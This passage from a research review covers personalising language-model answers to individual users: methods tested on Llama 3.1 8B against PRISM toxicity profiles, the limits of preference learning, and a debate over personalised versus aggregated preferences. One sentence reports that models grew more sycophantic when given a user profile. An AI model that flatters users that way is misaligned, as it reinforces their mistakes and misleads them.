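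Developers can also adapt a finished model without further training. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of matching Llama 3.1 8B's answers to individual users' tolerance of toxic language. Some methods change the prompt, some change the model's word choices as it writes, and some generate several answers and pick the closest match. The researchers estimated each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity from that user's ratings in PRISM. They then measured how much the model's answers differed in toxicity from the response the user had liked best.

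All seven methods reduced this distance, by 28% to 47%. The most effective method added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, but it was among the least personalised. It mostly made answers safer for everyone instead of focusing on what each user disliked, so an average improvement in fit does not show that a method personalises answers. This method also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

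The sensitivity profiles are also doubtful. Each is the average toxicity of the responses a user rated, with more weight on those the user disliked. A user who gave every response the same rating would get a profile that reflected only which responses they saw. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are a proxy for what users find harmful.

### Answers that nobody was shown

None of these methods can recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express, such as a wish for religious replies when all the candidates are secular. Distributional preference learning would show no unusual spread, MaxMin-RLHF might not identify the people who want religious replies as a group, and a calibrated ensemble could match every share without containing a function that favours religious replies. A personalised model would also miss the preference unless the user stated it. Deliberately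 varying the candidates can give annotators the chance to express such preferences, and developers could combine this with any of the methods.

### The dispute over personalisation

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. The argument draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of merging individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF, but the differing answers to the A, B, C example support the broader point that a developer who picks a method also picks whose preferences count for more.

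Gârbacea adds that a model trained for an average user may suit no real person well, and that the harm falls mostly on people with minority tastes. Adapting a reply's length or technical level to one reader does not harm other readers. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, personalised models did 15% to 30% better than other models.

One objection to personalisation is that it can reinforce a user's mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models became more sycophantic when given a profile of the user. Critics also worry about privacy, because a useful profile requires personal data and a system can infer political views or health problems from apparently harmless preferences. A company could use the same profile to manipulate the user.

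Other critics favor shared standards because giving everyone a different model makes it harder to audit any of them or to hold their developers responsible. Some questions also need one answer for everyone. A moderator must either remove a public post or leave it up, and a shared reference article can't state a different date for each reader. In such cases, developers or institutions still have to choose an aggregation rule.

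Gârbacea replies that style, format and technical level can vary freely, but that value-laden topics need safeguards such as user control and exposure to other views, and that factual accuracy and safety must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea also argues that a single model for everyone carries its own risk, because it can make people's opinions more alike. Halpern and colleagues take a middle position in their work on calibrated rewards. They deliberately keep the number of models small, partly to avoid echo chambers, and suggest that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues.

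Limits of this kind reduce the number of questions that need a common answer, but somebody still has to decide for everyone where the limits lie. The hardest cases may be ones that look like matters of style, such as emphasis, which Gârbacea lists among the things a model can safely adapt. Two users who ask about rent control could each get an accurate reply that puts the evidence for their own side first, and both could become more certain of their views.
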